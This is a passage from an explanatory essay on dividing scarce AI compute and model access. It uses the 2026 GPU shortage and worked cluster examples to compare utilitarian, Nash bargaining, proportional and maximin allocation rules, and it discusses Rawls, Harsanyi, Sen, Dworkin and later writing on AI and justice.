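# Fair Division of AI Compute and Model Access: Maximin, Proportional and Nash Bargaining Rules

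## Why AI resources have to be divided, and the terms of the problem

Fair division is a field of economics and mathematics that studies how to split a resource among parties who together want more of it than there is. The resources here are computing power ("compute"), access to AI models, and the money and other benefits that the models yield. Welfare economics and bargaining theory offer several rules for deciding who gets how much of each. An allocation rule is a procedure for determining each claimant's share from the resources available and the claimants' circumstances. A claimant is any party with a share at stake, such as a developer, a research group, a user or a country.

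### The shortage of compute in 2026

Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one AI chip for one hour. Nvidia sells graphics processing units (GPUs) for AI work, and Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. In late 2026 even very rich companies could not get as many GPU-hours as they wanted. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft expected to spend about $170 billion on capital projects that year.

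In a podcast interview the same month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to secure capacity in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He also said that companies across the industry wished they had planned for twice the supply. More money does not fix the shortage quickly, because Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead. Pichai traced the supply of 2026 to choices he made in 2024.

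The shortage is uneven, though. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some developers committed to more servers than they could use. In the week to November 28, the implied rental price of Nvidia's B200 chip rose 4.7% to $9.52 per GPU-hour, while that of the more expensive B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Prices for two older chips, the H100 and H200, also rose that week, which is hard to reconcile with a general glut.

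Somebody has to divide a resource when the claimants together want more than they can get at prices they can pay, even if the resource has not run out. A university laboratory, for example, may be unable to afford all the compute it wants while servers sit unsold in a warehouse.

### Who decides now

Sellers mostly decide who gets AI compute, through prices and contracts. When a company like Anthropic or OpenAI signs a partnership deal, it buys reserved GPU capacity, network bandwidth and storage rather than buildings, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026). Other companies, including Meta, buy chips in bulk. The seller may also be a competitor. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, now makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, and has sidelined some of its own AI projects, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions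 renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026).

Price alone does not determine who gets AI capacity. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not supply as much capacity as Meta wanted. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits affected several Google customers, Meta most of all, and that Meta told its staff to use fewer tokens, the chunks of text by which providers meter model use. This last detail comes from three unnamed people, and neither company would comment. Google limited the quantity instead of raising the price to reduce demand, as a textbook seller would, so it had to decide which customers would get less than they wanted.

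Managers inside the large laboratories make the same kind of decision without using prices. *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (Haranas, 2026) reprints remarks from July in which Pichai set out Google's order of priority. Google first covers what it needs "to compete at the frontier" of AI development, and its consumer and business products then share the rest with outside customers. This is a priority queue in which Google DeepMind, the company's research laboratory, comes first. Google's cloud division had a backlog of $514 billion at the time. EconoTimes reports that by October Pichai was openly describing the policy as "forgoing short-term revenues", though he didn't say how much. None of the rules below would produce this queue except by coincidence, but it may still be sensible for a company that believes its future depends on one claimant.

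Public programmes such as the US National Science Foundation's pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which began in 2024, and the European Union's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, award computing time to researchers who submit proposals. The amounts are small compared with what the companies control, but officials running these programmes most need a rule they can state and defend in public, because they cannot simply sell the time to the highest bidder. Governments also regulate the market as a whole. The United States has required licences since 2022 for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and governments can limit who may use or test certain models.

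### What there is to divide

Compute is a rival good, so one party's use leaves less for others. It is also perishable, because a GPU-hour left idle on Tuesday cannot be used on Friday. A slow or contentious allocation procedure therefore wastes some of the compute it is meant to divide.

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so in principle a thousand users could have it as easily as one. But every answer takes chip time to produce, so when chips are short, use of the model becomes rival too, as Meta found. When a developer lets only a few outside researchers test a powerful model, the restriction is usually deliberate, because the model could be misused or competitors might learn from it. Each extra tester takes little away from the others but adds to the risk, and a rule for dividing a scarce resource is not obviously the right way to manage that risk.

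Money is easy to divide, at least mechanically. It can be split to the cent and transferred, so a party that loses out on compute can accept cash as compensation. Other benefits of AI, such as better medical care or a workforce that knows how to use the technology, cannot simply be transferred from one country to another.

### The terms, on a small example

An invented example can illustrate all the basic terms. Two research groups, North and South, share a university cluster with 200 GPU-hours a day. North's experiments need one GPU-hour each, and South's need four. If the groups cannot agree on a division, the university lends the cluster to somebody else and both get nothing.

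Utility is a number that measures how well off a claimant is with what it receives. Here, a group's utility is the number of experiments it finishes in a day. With 100 GPU-hours, North has a utility of 100 and South has a utility of 25.

The feasible allocations are all the divisions that the resource permits. If North finishes *n* experiments and South finishes *s*, the pair is feasible when

n + 4s ≤ 200,

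with neither number below zero. On a graph with North's utility along the bottom and South's up the side, these pairs fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (200, 0) and (0, 50). An allocation rule picks one point in the triangle.

An allocation is Pareto efficient when no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose the university gives North 60 of the cluster's 200 hours and South 100. This division is not Pareto efficient, because 40 hours sit idle and either group could have them without taking any from the other. Pareto efficiency only tests for waste, so every division that uses all 200 hours is Pareto efficient, including those that give the whole cluster to North or to South.

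The disagreement point is what each party would have if they reached no agreement. In the example it is (0, 0). Suppose North owns an old machine, good for 40 experiments a day, which it would have to scrap on joining the shared cluster. The disagreement point becomes (40, 0), and North has no reason to accept any division that gives it fewer than 40 GPU-hours. Real claimants try to improve their disagreement points. Constantin reports that after Google's limits began to affect Meta, it shifted more of its workload to its own model, Muse Spark, to depend less on outside suppliers. As that model improves, Meta loses less if it can't reach an agreement with Google.

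The utilitarian rule chooses the allocation with the largest sum of utilities. North can run one experiment per GPU-hour, and South can run a quarter of one. Moving an hour from South to North therefore always raises the total, so the rule gives North all the hours. North runs 200 experiments and South runs none.

South will object that its experiments are bigger and perhaps more valuable, which is a fair complaint about the utilities. Adding North's experiments to South's treats one of each as equally good. That is an interpersonal comparison, a judgment about how one claimant's gain compares with another's. If the university decided that one of South's experiments was worth five of North's, South's 50 experiments would count for 250 against North's 200, and the same rule would give South the entire cluster, even though the chips and the groups had not changed.

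### Three rules

Maximin chooses the allocation that makes the worst-off claimant as well off as possible. It became prominent through John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which proposed a related principle for a society's basic institutions.

Proportional division gives each claimant the same fraction of its claim. The idea is at least as old as Aristotle, who held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that just shares are proportional to merit.

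The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

To run proportional division on the cluster, the university needs to know what each group claims. Say that North asks for 200 GPU-hours and South for 300. The claims come to 500, there are 200 hours to give, and so each group gets 40% of its request. With the disagreement point at (0, 0) and one experiment counting the same as another, the results are:

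| Rule | GPU-hours to North | GPU-hours to South | North's experiments | South's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Nash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Proportional | 80 | 120 | 80 | 30 |
| Maximin | 40 | 160 | 40 | 40 |

The Nash division has the largest product, 100 × 25 = 2,500, against 2,400 for the proportional division, 1,600 for maximin and zero for the utilitarian one. Maximin equalizes the two groups because, whenever one is behind, moving hours to it makes the worse-off group better off.

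All four divisions are Pareto efficient, but South's share ranges from nothing to four-fifths of the cluster, depending on the rule. Proportional division depends on the groups' claims and not on what they achieve with the hours, while the other three rules depend on how each group turns hours into results. Only the Nash solution takes the disagreement point into account. When North's old machine is included, the Nash solution gives North 120 hours and South 80, since (120 − 40) × 20 = 1,600 is then the largest product available. North gets 20 more hours of the shared cluster than it would without the old machine to fall back on. Defenders of the three rules disagree about whether that is fair or merely realistic.

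### What the example takes for granted

The cluster had 200 GPU-hours a day, whatever the groups did. A fixed supply is a reasonable description of real compute over a few months, given the lead times Pichai described, but it is plainly wrong over several years. Amazon alone expected capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, by Chittum's account. Claimants also add supply themselves. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes companies that used to lease all the capacity they resold, but started buying chips when leases became hard to find. Scarcity can also make the existing supply go further. In *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, 龙's Chinese account of the October interview, Pichai argues that some constraint is good for researchers because it pushes them towards more efficient algorithms. If the way compute is divided today affects how much there is tomorrow,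 a rule based only on today's total could be fair and still leave everyone worse off.

The example also treated compute as if it could be divided at any point. If South gets 30 hours, it finishes seven experiments and has two hours left that it can't use. The problem is much worse for a group that wants to train a large model, since half the necessary chips may produce no model at all. GPU-hours also differ in value. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an hour on an H100 rented for $2.74 in mid-October on one index of transactions. The B200 reading six weeks later was more than three times that. The two figures come from different measures, so the exact ratio means little, but a group promised 100 hours on the newer chip would not accept 100 on the older one.

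Finally, the university believed what the groups told it. South asked for 300 hours and received 120. Had it asked for 600, the claims would have totaled 800, each group would have received a quarter of its request, and South would have received 150, with all of the extra coming from North. North can inflate its request too, and then the requests stop carrying any information. Basing shares on past use instead of requests is not safe either. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* describes a craze in Silicon Valley for "tokenmaxxing", in which technology workers compete to use the most tokens to show how thoroughly they have adopted AI. If next month's allowance depended on this month's consumption, they would also have a practical reason to do so.

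## Deciding who counts and what counts as a benefit

Before applying any rule, the university in the cluster example chose to treat research groups as the claimants and to measure how well off they were by the experiments they finished. Theories of distributive justice differ on both choices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains, the recipients may be individual people or groups, and some theories concern income or opportunities while others concern welfare.

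A slightly larger example shows why this matters for compute. A public programme has 660 GPU-hours to divide among a commercial developer, a university group and a safety-evaluation team, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The developer gets 3 units of useful output from each GPU-hour, the university group gets 2 and the evaluation team gets 1. If the three receive *d*, *u* and *e* hours, the programme must keep to

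d + u + e ≤ 660,

and their outputs are 3d, 2u and e.

With 220 hours each, the developer produces 660 units, the university group 440 and the evaluation team 220. To equalize output, the programme would have to give the evaluation team three times as many hours as the developer. If the evaluation team could use only 150 hours, perhaps because it had only a few models to test, its output would stop at 150 units however many hours the programme offered.

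### Organizations or the people they serve

An allocator who wants to help the worst-off has to decide whether that means the worst-off organization or the worst-off people. Suppose a start-up with 50 GPU-hours a week runs a tax-planning service for 500 wealthy investors, while a public-health institute with 500 hours a week reads X-rays for 20,000 patients in poor districts. A programme has 100 more hours a week to give. If organizations are the claimants and their hours are the measure, maximin gives all 100 to the start-up, which has a tenth of the institute's compute. If the users are the claimants, the same rule favours the patients, who have 0.025 hours each against the investors' 0.1 and are also poorer.

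Rawls compared representatives of groups rather than individuals, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*. The programme could likewise compare a typical patient with a typical investor instead of interviewing 20,000 patients. This hides the differences within each group, though, and it doesn't work for some research, such as a project in pure mathematics, because nobody can list the people who will eventually benefit.

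Organizations are easier to deal with, because a programme can sign contracts with them and meter what they use. But the boundaries between organizations depend partly on how they register. If the programme divides its 660 hours equally and the university group registers as two laboratories, four claimants instead of three get 165 hours each, and the university's researchers get 330 hours in total instead of 220. A sensible compromise is to award hours to organizations but judge their applications by whom the work would help, which requires someone to check afterwards that it did help them.

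### Hours, output, preferences or primary goods

GPU-hours are easy to count, but they are only a means, and claimants differ in what they can do with them. Useful output is closer to the purpose, if someone can define a unit for it. A programme could also measure how far each claimant's preferences are satisfied, which is how economists often understand utility. Under this measure, oddly, a group with modest hopes counts as well off with very little compute.

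Rawls used a different measure, primary goods, which are all-purpose means that people would want whatever else they want: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. His difference principle, which requires inequalities in a society's basic institutions to benefit the least advantaged most, judges advantage by these goods and not by happiness. Combining them into a single index is awkward. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls proposed asking which combination a representative of the least advantaged group would rationally prefer, and he admitted that this relied on "intuitive estimates". For most people a GPU-hour isn't a primary good, since they could do nothing with it. A programme that adopted Rawls's measure would therefore have to measure the income and opportunities that came from the hours.

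The economist Amartya Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, a lecture he gave at Stanford and published the next year, argued that neither utility nor primary goods are enough. He began with the utilitarian rule. Imagine a fixed income to divide between two people, one of whom has a disability and gets half as much utility as the other from any given income. To put numbers on it, let the total be 100 and let utility grow with the square root of income. If the person without the disability receives *x*, the sum of utilities is

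2√x + √(100 − x),

which is largest when x is 80. The disabled person gets the other 20. Equal shares would have left the disabled person with half of the other's utility, and the utilitarian division leaves a quarter.

The difference principle doesn't fix this, because it gives a disabled person neither more nor less on account of the disability. Two people can have the same income and rights whatever their health. Sen saw an element of "fetishism" here, because Rawls treated goods as advantage itself, when advantage is a relation between goods and people. Total utility is not a reliable guide either, because a disabled person with a cheerful temperament may be as happy as anyone else and still be unable to get around.

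Sen therefore proposed comparing people's basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, get enough to eat and take part in community life. He conceded that weighing one capability against another is hard, that the weights would depend on the society, and that equality of basic capabilities is only a partial guide to what is good.

Sen objected that equal shares of primary goods ignore differences in what people can do with them, and the same objection applies to equal allowances of GPU-hours. A group with an experienced engineer can start training on the first day, while a group without one may spend half its allowance getting the software to run. On Sen's approach, the programme would check whether each group can do basic things such as adapt an existing model to its own data or finish a safety test before the model's release. An engineer might then help the second group more than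 extra GPU-hours would.

### Expensive tastes and wasted compute

If the programme gives more to those who get less out of each hour, it has to decide what to do about claimants who get less only because they have expensive tastes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagined a wealthy man writing his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, and the rest include a would-be politician, a poet with humble needs and a sculptor who works in costly materials. If the father wants his children to have equal welfare, he must leave the playboy more than the poet. Most people would find that unfair, though they would accept a larger share for the blind child. Dworkin thought the politician and the sculptor fell in between.

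Dworkin also argued that equal welfare was incoherent as a basis for fair shares, at least if welfare means how successful people judge their lives to be. His Jack and Jill have the same resources, similar health and about the same enjoyment from day to day. Jack thinks that any busy life is valuable, while Jill has higher standards and rates her own life low. They differ only in their beliefs, which doesn't seem a reason to move money from Jack to Jill. Dworkin suggested comparing how much each could *reasonably* regret instead. But nobody can reasonably regret lacking more than a fair share of resources, so we have to know what a fair share is before we can measure anyone's success, and therefore can't use success to determine fair shares.

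Dworkin preferred equality of resources. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island each receive the same number of tokens and bid for the island's resources at auction. The outcome should be envy-free, meaning that nobody prefers another's bundle to their own, because anyone who did could have spent their tokens on it. A survivor who spends tokens on a luxury has fewer left for everything else.

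The economists Duncan Foley and Hal Varian had already developed the idea of an envy-free allocation, as an *Editors' Note* to an essay by Varian points out. In *Dworkin's auction*, Heath (2004) objected that Dworkin misunderstood how the auction works and that the auction has no conceptual connection with envy-freeness.

Dworkin held people responsible for "option luck", the results of deliberate gambles, but not for "brute luck", such as blindness from birth. A research group that stakes its allowance on a risky training run and loses has had bad option luck. If a power cut destroys the run, that is brute luck, unless the group could have insured against it by saving its work. Dworkin asked how much disability insurance an average person would buy without knowing whether they had a disability. He then had to explain why the imaginary policy should cover blindness but not a taste for plovers'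 eggs, a problem set out in Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*. One answer is that people who love plovers' eggs don't usually regard their taste as a misfortune.

Suppose the evaluation team in the 660-hour example gets only 1 unit per GPU-hour because its software runs every test twice by mistake. If the programme equalizes output, the team receives 360 hours and every claimant produces 360 units. If the team fixes its software, it gets 2 units per hour, its equal-output share falls to 247.5 hours, and every claimant produces 495 units. The mistake therefore reduces the output of the developer and the university group by 135 units each. If the programme instead gives everyone 220 hours, the mistake reduces only the team's output, from 440 units to 220.

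Equality of resources supports the equal hours in this case. The answer is less clear if the team's software is fine and safety testing takes a lot of compute, for instance because dangerous failures are rare and only show up in large samples. The team chose this work, which makes it more like Dworkin's sculptor than like the blind child. Its claim looks stronger if a government asked it to do the testing.

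In the plainer cases, a programme can estimate how many hours competent software would need for the same task and base the award on that figure. A group with a demanding task still gets the hours it needs, but no group gets extra hours to cover its own waste. The harder case is a group that wastes compute because it can't afford an engineer, where Dworkin would presumably want to know whether the group had chosen to spend the money on something else.

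### When the claimants are citizens

Rawls wrote his principles for a society's basic institutions. Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that they also apply to some AI systems. He describes the basic structure of society as a mixture of human and technological parts. AI systems already influence who gets parole, welfare payments, public housing and loans, and this changes how the institutions that make these decisions work.

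He gives two grounds for applying Rawls's principles to such systems. The first is what Rawls called background justice. Many individually fair transactions can add up to inequality so large that some people have to accept whatever terms the rich and powerful offer. Societies need institutions to correct this, and algorithms now make or shape many of the relevant decisions. The second is that these systems profoundly affect people's life chances.

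A system that speeds up most welfare applications but leaves the poorest applicants worse off fails the difference principle, however efficient it is. Even a system that helps the poorest a little may fail, because Gabriel requires it to make the worst-off at least as well off as any other possible design would. He doesn't think taxing the winners afterwards is enough, partly because money can't fully make up for lost self-respect. He is more cautious outside the basic structure. Search engines and recommendation systems affect people's lives, but he finds their role in background justice less clear.

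Philosophers also dispute whether private companies belong to the basic structure. *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems* (Westerstrand, 2025) reviews the debate. Some, such as Abraham Singer, would exclude corporations and have the state regulate them. Westerstrand would include the providers of influential digital systems, because they now hold power over people's lives and she thinks regulation alone is inadequate. On her view, Google's policy of serving its own research laboratory first would arguably need a justification that citizens could accept, whereas on Singer's view Google could set its own priorities within the law.

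Gabriel's argument is about people, and it supports a claim to the compute that AI systems run on only where that compute would help the people who have least. A welfare agency may have a duty to choose the AI system that is best for its poorest applicants, but that does not mean anyone owes GPU-hours to the agency's smallest contractor.

Citizens may also have claims to the use of AI itself. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) proposes comparing people's AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, by availability, quality and quantity. Availability includes whether someone can afford an agent and knows how to use it, and whether a company offers one in their country. Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to other software and disposition. Disposition matters because an aggressive agent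 may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Quantity matters because a user with many agents can pursue a problem along several paths at once, although each additional near-identical agent helps less.

These comparisons go beyond formal access, much as Sen's went beyond goods. Two people with the same subscription can get very different results if only one knows how to direct an agent and check its work. People with few alternatives may also rely more on their agents, so an outage would hurt them more.

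Agents also compete with one another. If a landlord's agents become better negotiators, a tenant may get a worse lease even if the tenant's own agent is as good as before. The 660-hour example assumes that each claimant's output depends only on its own hours, which is not true of agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that the weaker agent tends to lose when agents negotiate, but leaves open whether this is more troubling than existing inequalities. Agents could also reduce the power that online platforms have over their users.

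Sharp and colleagues do not say what distribution of agents would be fair, but they consider "universal basic agency" promising. It would treat access to agents as one of Rawls's primary goods and guarantee everyone an agent of sufficient quality, even if others had better ones or more of them. This minimum is less than Rawls's difference principle would demand. Sharp and colleagues do not specify what quality would be sufficient.

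### Comparing one claimant with another

Maximin requires comparing levels (whether one claimant is better off than another) to identify the worst-off claimant. The utilitarian rule requires comparing gains and losses to determine whether moving an hour helps one claimant more than it hurts another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls comparisons of gains and losses unit comparisons.

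Changing the scale shows why the two rules need different information. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) uses an example in which two people get utilities of 40 and 70 from the first alternative and 50 each from the second. The table adds two changes of scale.

| Scores | First alternative | Second alternative | Utilitarian choice | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
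| Original | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | First | Second |
| 30 added to all of the first person's scores | 70, 70 | 80, 50 | First | First |
| 70 relabelled as 55 for both people | 40, 55 | 50, 50 | Second | Second |

Adding 30 to one person's scores raises both sums equally, so the utilitarian choice stays the same, but it changes who is worse off, so the maximin choice switches. Relabelling 70 as 55 keeps the levels in the same order, so the maximin choice stays the same, but the smaller gap reverses the utilitarian choice. The Nash solution doesn't require comparing levels or gains between people, because doubling one claimant's gains doubles every product and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

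Some economists have rejected such comparisons, including Kenneth Arrow, who wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether utilities can be compared depends on what they measure. Pleasure is hard to compare because each person feels only their own. Satisfied preferences can be compared by treating everyone's best outcomes as equal and everyone's worst outcomes as equal, but then a modest eater with cheap food may count as no better off than a gourmet with caviar, which brings back the problem of expensive tastes. Comparisons of resources or primary goods are less open to this objection.

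Treating the units in the 660-hour example as comparable under the utilitarian rule assumes that a unit of the developer's product work is worth as much as a unit of university research or safety testing, and that the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first. Under maximin, it assumes that claimants with the same output are equally well off, although the developer may have a large cluster of its own and the evaluation team may have no other compute.

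The choice of unit can greatly change the allocation. If the programme counted the evaluation team's output in batches of ten, the team would get a tenth of a unit per GPU-hour, and maximin would give it about 609 of the 660 hours instead of 360, even though its work hadn't changed. Morreau and Weymark point out that the opposite can also happen, since the scores stay the same if everyone's well-being halves and someone also halves the unit. They conclude that utility numbers can't be interpreted until someone specifies the scale.

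The programme could choose its units so that each represents the same social importance. Sen observed that this makes the utilitarian rule uncontroversial mainly "because it says so little", as the moral decisions have already been made in choosing the scale. Having one panel score all three claimants' work and publish its reasons would still be worthwhile, because the claimants could then dispute the scores of 3, 2 and 1. The 150-hour limit in the variant is much easier to check, because any hours beyond it would go unused.

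## Maximin: doing the best for the worst-off

The best-known argument for putting the worst-off claimant first comes from Rawls. But he was writing about whole societies and later warned against using the rule on small problems, so his argument may not help someone dividing a compute cluster.

### The original position

Rawls's original position is an imagined situation in which people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. The parties are behind a "veil of ignorance", so they know general facts about economics and psychology but nothing about their own class, talents, religion or what they want from life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes their choice as a selection from a list of conceptions of justice, including several kinds of utilitarianism. The parties compare these in pairs and agree on the one that best secures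 their own share of primary goods. They don't bargain, because they all have the same information and interests.

Since any of them might turn out to be poor, they need a way to choose under uncertainty. Maximin can serve as a decision rule here: pick the option whose worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of any other option. Rawls suggested choosing as if your enemy were going to assign you your place in society. He didn't recommend this for everyday life, and wrote that maximin "is not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He thought it rational under three conditions:

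- The chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- Maximin picks an option that guarantees something the chooser can live with, so that gains above this minimum matter comparatively little.
- Every other option could turn out in a way the chooser could not accept.

Rawls held that the original position meets all three. His principles guarantee everyone equal basic liberties, fair opportunities and an adequate minimum income. Under a utilitarian constitution, a religious minority could lose its freedom if that raised the total. The choice is also permanent, so nobody can recover from a bad result by choosing again. Rawls later said that the guaranteed minimum and the unacceptable alternatives matter most, and that the missing probabilities play only a minor part. Even parties with some idea of their odds should therefore refuse the gamble.

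According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls used this argument mainly to defend the basic liberties and a guaranteed social minimum. If a rival conception of justice also guaranteed these, its worst outcome would be acceptable too, and maximin would no longer be the rational rule, even behind the veil. Rawls therefore needed other arguments for the difference principle.

### A principle for societies, not for clusters

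The difference principle applies to a society's basic institutions as a whole, so it can conflict with maximin as a rule for sharing one good. Suppose a government gives all the hours in a public compute programme to a drug developer, and the resulting medicines and tax revenue help the poorest citizens more than any other use of the hours would. The difference principle favours this arrangement, but maximin among the applicants rules it out because the other applicants get nothing.

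In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguished the maximin standard of fairness from the decision rule of the same name. He called them "two very different things" and defended the standard without relying on the rule. He also described maximin as "a macro not a micro principle", not meant for small-scale situations such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students.

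Rawls was answering an example from the economist John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), in which a doctor has two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months from the drug. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient would get the drug because they are worse off, although the other patient would benefit far more. In a postscript, Harsanyi called Rawls's answer "a singularly inept defense". He argued that the case has nothing to do with scale, because a health service must also decide whether scarce staff should treat the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly sick, and that decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people must be involved before moral principles change.

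A university dividing a cluster among its research groups closely resembles Rawls's own example of a case the difference principle does not cover, so his theory does not support calling an equal-output rule for a cluster "Rawlsian". The theory applies more naturally to the rules under which people own, buy and rent compute. Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana*, argues that the difference principle covers much of property and contract law, though not all of the law on injuries.

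The best reply defends the rule without relying on him. No applicant owns public GPU-hours in advance, so each can reasonably ask why it should end up with less than the others. The rule is also easy to state and doesn't require measuring gains. Harsanyi himself thought maximin could be a useful approximation in applied work such as tax policy, for much the same reason. If he is right that scale makes no moral difference, any reasons to favour the worst-off in a society should also count for something in a laboratory.

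A follower of Rawls can answer that the stakes make the difference, not the number of people. People can't easily leave a society's basic institutions, but a group that does badly in one round of compute awards can apply again. The organizers also often have a fair idea of each applicant's chances. Of Rawls's three conditions, the threat of an unacceptable outcome is the most likely to hold for a cluster. A doctoral student, for example, may be unable to finish a thesis without a certain number of compute hours. That is a reason to guarantee the student those hours, but not to equalize everyone's output.

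### Filling up the levels

An allocator who adopts maximin can find the allocation with a simple procedure. The allocator starts every claimant at zero utility and raises all their utilities at the same pace, giving each claimant the hours it needs to keep up. When one claimant's utility can rise no further, the allocator holds it at that level and keeps raising the others. The procedure ends when the hours run out or no claimant's utility can rise further.

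In the 660-hour example, with outputs of 3, 2 and 1 units per hour, bringing all three claimants to a level of *t* units takes

t/3 + t/2 + t = 11t/6

hours. Setting this equal to 660 gives *t* = 360. The developer needs 120 hours to reach that level, the university group 180 and the evaluation team 360. No other division does better by the worst-off claimant, because anyone who rises above 360 units must take hours from someone else, who then falls below it.

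The three together produce 1,080 units. The utilitarian rule would give all 660 hours to the developer and produce 1,980. Maximin therefore produces 900 fewer units, and it gives the most compute to the least productive user. It does so whenever claimants start from zero and none reaches a limit, because each one's hours are then inversely proportional to its output per hour. A claimant that produces a third as much per hour as another gets three times the hours, which gives claimants a motive to understate their productivity.

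In the variant, the evaluation team can use only 150 hours, which changes the calculation. Maximin raises all three claimants together to 150 units, which takes 50 hours for the developer, 75 for the university group and 150 for the team. The team's allocation then stops growing, with 385 hours still to give out.

Maximin does not determine how to use those 385 hours. The worst-off claimant has 150 units either way, so maximin ranks every division of the remaining hours equally, along with leaving the chips idle. Leximin breaks the tie by making the second worst-off claimant as well off as possible, then the third, and so on. Harsanyi notes that Rawls favoured this version where a case needed a more specific principle. The programme applies it by continuing the procedure. Raising the developer and the university group by one unit each takes 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6 of an hour, so 385 hours raise both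 by 462 units, to 612. The final division is 204 hours for the developer, 306 for the university group and 150 for the team.

Because of the team's limit, the other two produce 612 units each instead of 360, and total output rises to 1,374 units. If the programme broke the tie by total output instead, it would give all 385 spare hours to the developer. Total output would then be 1,605 units, but the university group would stay at 150.

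Claimants may also start from different levels. Suppose the developer has its own cluster and already produces 900 units, and the programme counts everything a claimant produces. The programme then gives all 660 hours to the university group and the team, because both stay below the developer's level even with all the hours. Raising both by one unit takes 1.5 hours, so they reach 440 units each, with 220 hours going to the university group, 440 to the team and none to the developer. Whether an allocator counts outside resources can matter more than the choice between maximin and leximin.

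### An equal chance of every position

Harsanyi had used a thought experiment like the original position in the 1950s, before Rawls did, and he drew the opposite conclusion from it. In his version, the chooser has an equal chance of taking the place of each member of society, from the best-off to the worst-off. A rational chooser maximizes expected utility. With *n* people and a chance of 1/n for each place, this is

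(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n,

the average utility of everyone in the society. The same veil of ignorance therefore leads to utilitarianism.

If one unit of output counts as one unit of utility, Harsanyi's argument favours giving the developer all 660 hours. The chooser then has a one-in-three chance of 1,980 units and a two-in-three chance of nothing, an average of 660, whereas maximin guarantees 360.

Much of this recklessness comes from treating output as utility. Harsanyi measured utility by the gambles a person would accept, so his measure already allows for a first unit mattering far more than a thousandth. If utility grows with the square root of output, as in the earlier version of Sen's example about dividing income, average utility is highest when the developer gets 330 hours, the university group 220 and the team 110. Everyone gets some hours, but the order is still the reverse of maximin's,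 with the most productive claimant getting the most.

Rawls objected to measuring utility by people's choices between gambles, because he thought attitudes to gambling have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000 is showing how much the $1,000 would mean to them, which is just what an impartial judge should want to know.

Rawls also refused to assign probabilities in the original position without evidence for them. Harsanyi replied that a rational person can't avoid assigning them. If someone must choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses, their choice shows which result they think is at least as likely as the other. By the same reasoning, people who follow maximin act as if the worst outcome were almost certain. They would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a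 dull one in New York because the plane to Chicago might crash, however small the risk.

Rawls had already agreed that maximin is usually a bad decision rule, so the Chicago case doesn't refute him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that caution is rational when the stakes are high and the choice is permanent, which is why even people who are not especially timid insure their houses. Even someone who enjoys risk should be careful in the original position, because a person born into a repressive society may have few chances to take risks.

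For a cluster that the university reallocates every quarter, Harsanyi has the better argument, if the utilities reflect how much each group needs its first few hours. Rawls's reply applies where a bad allocation does damage that later ones can't repair.

### One claimant who takes everything

Harsanyi's other objection is that the difference principle gives the worst-off person absolute priority, however small that person's gain and however large everyone else's loss. One of his examples is an extremely expensive treatment that would help a severely disabled person very slightly but deprive some of the most brilliant students of higher education.

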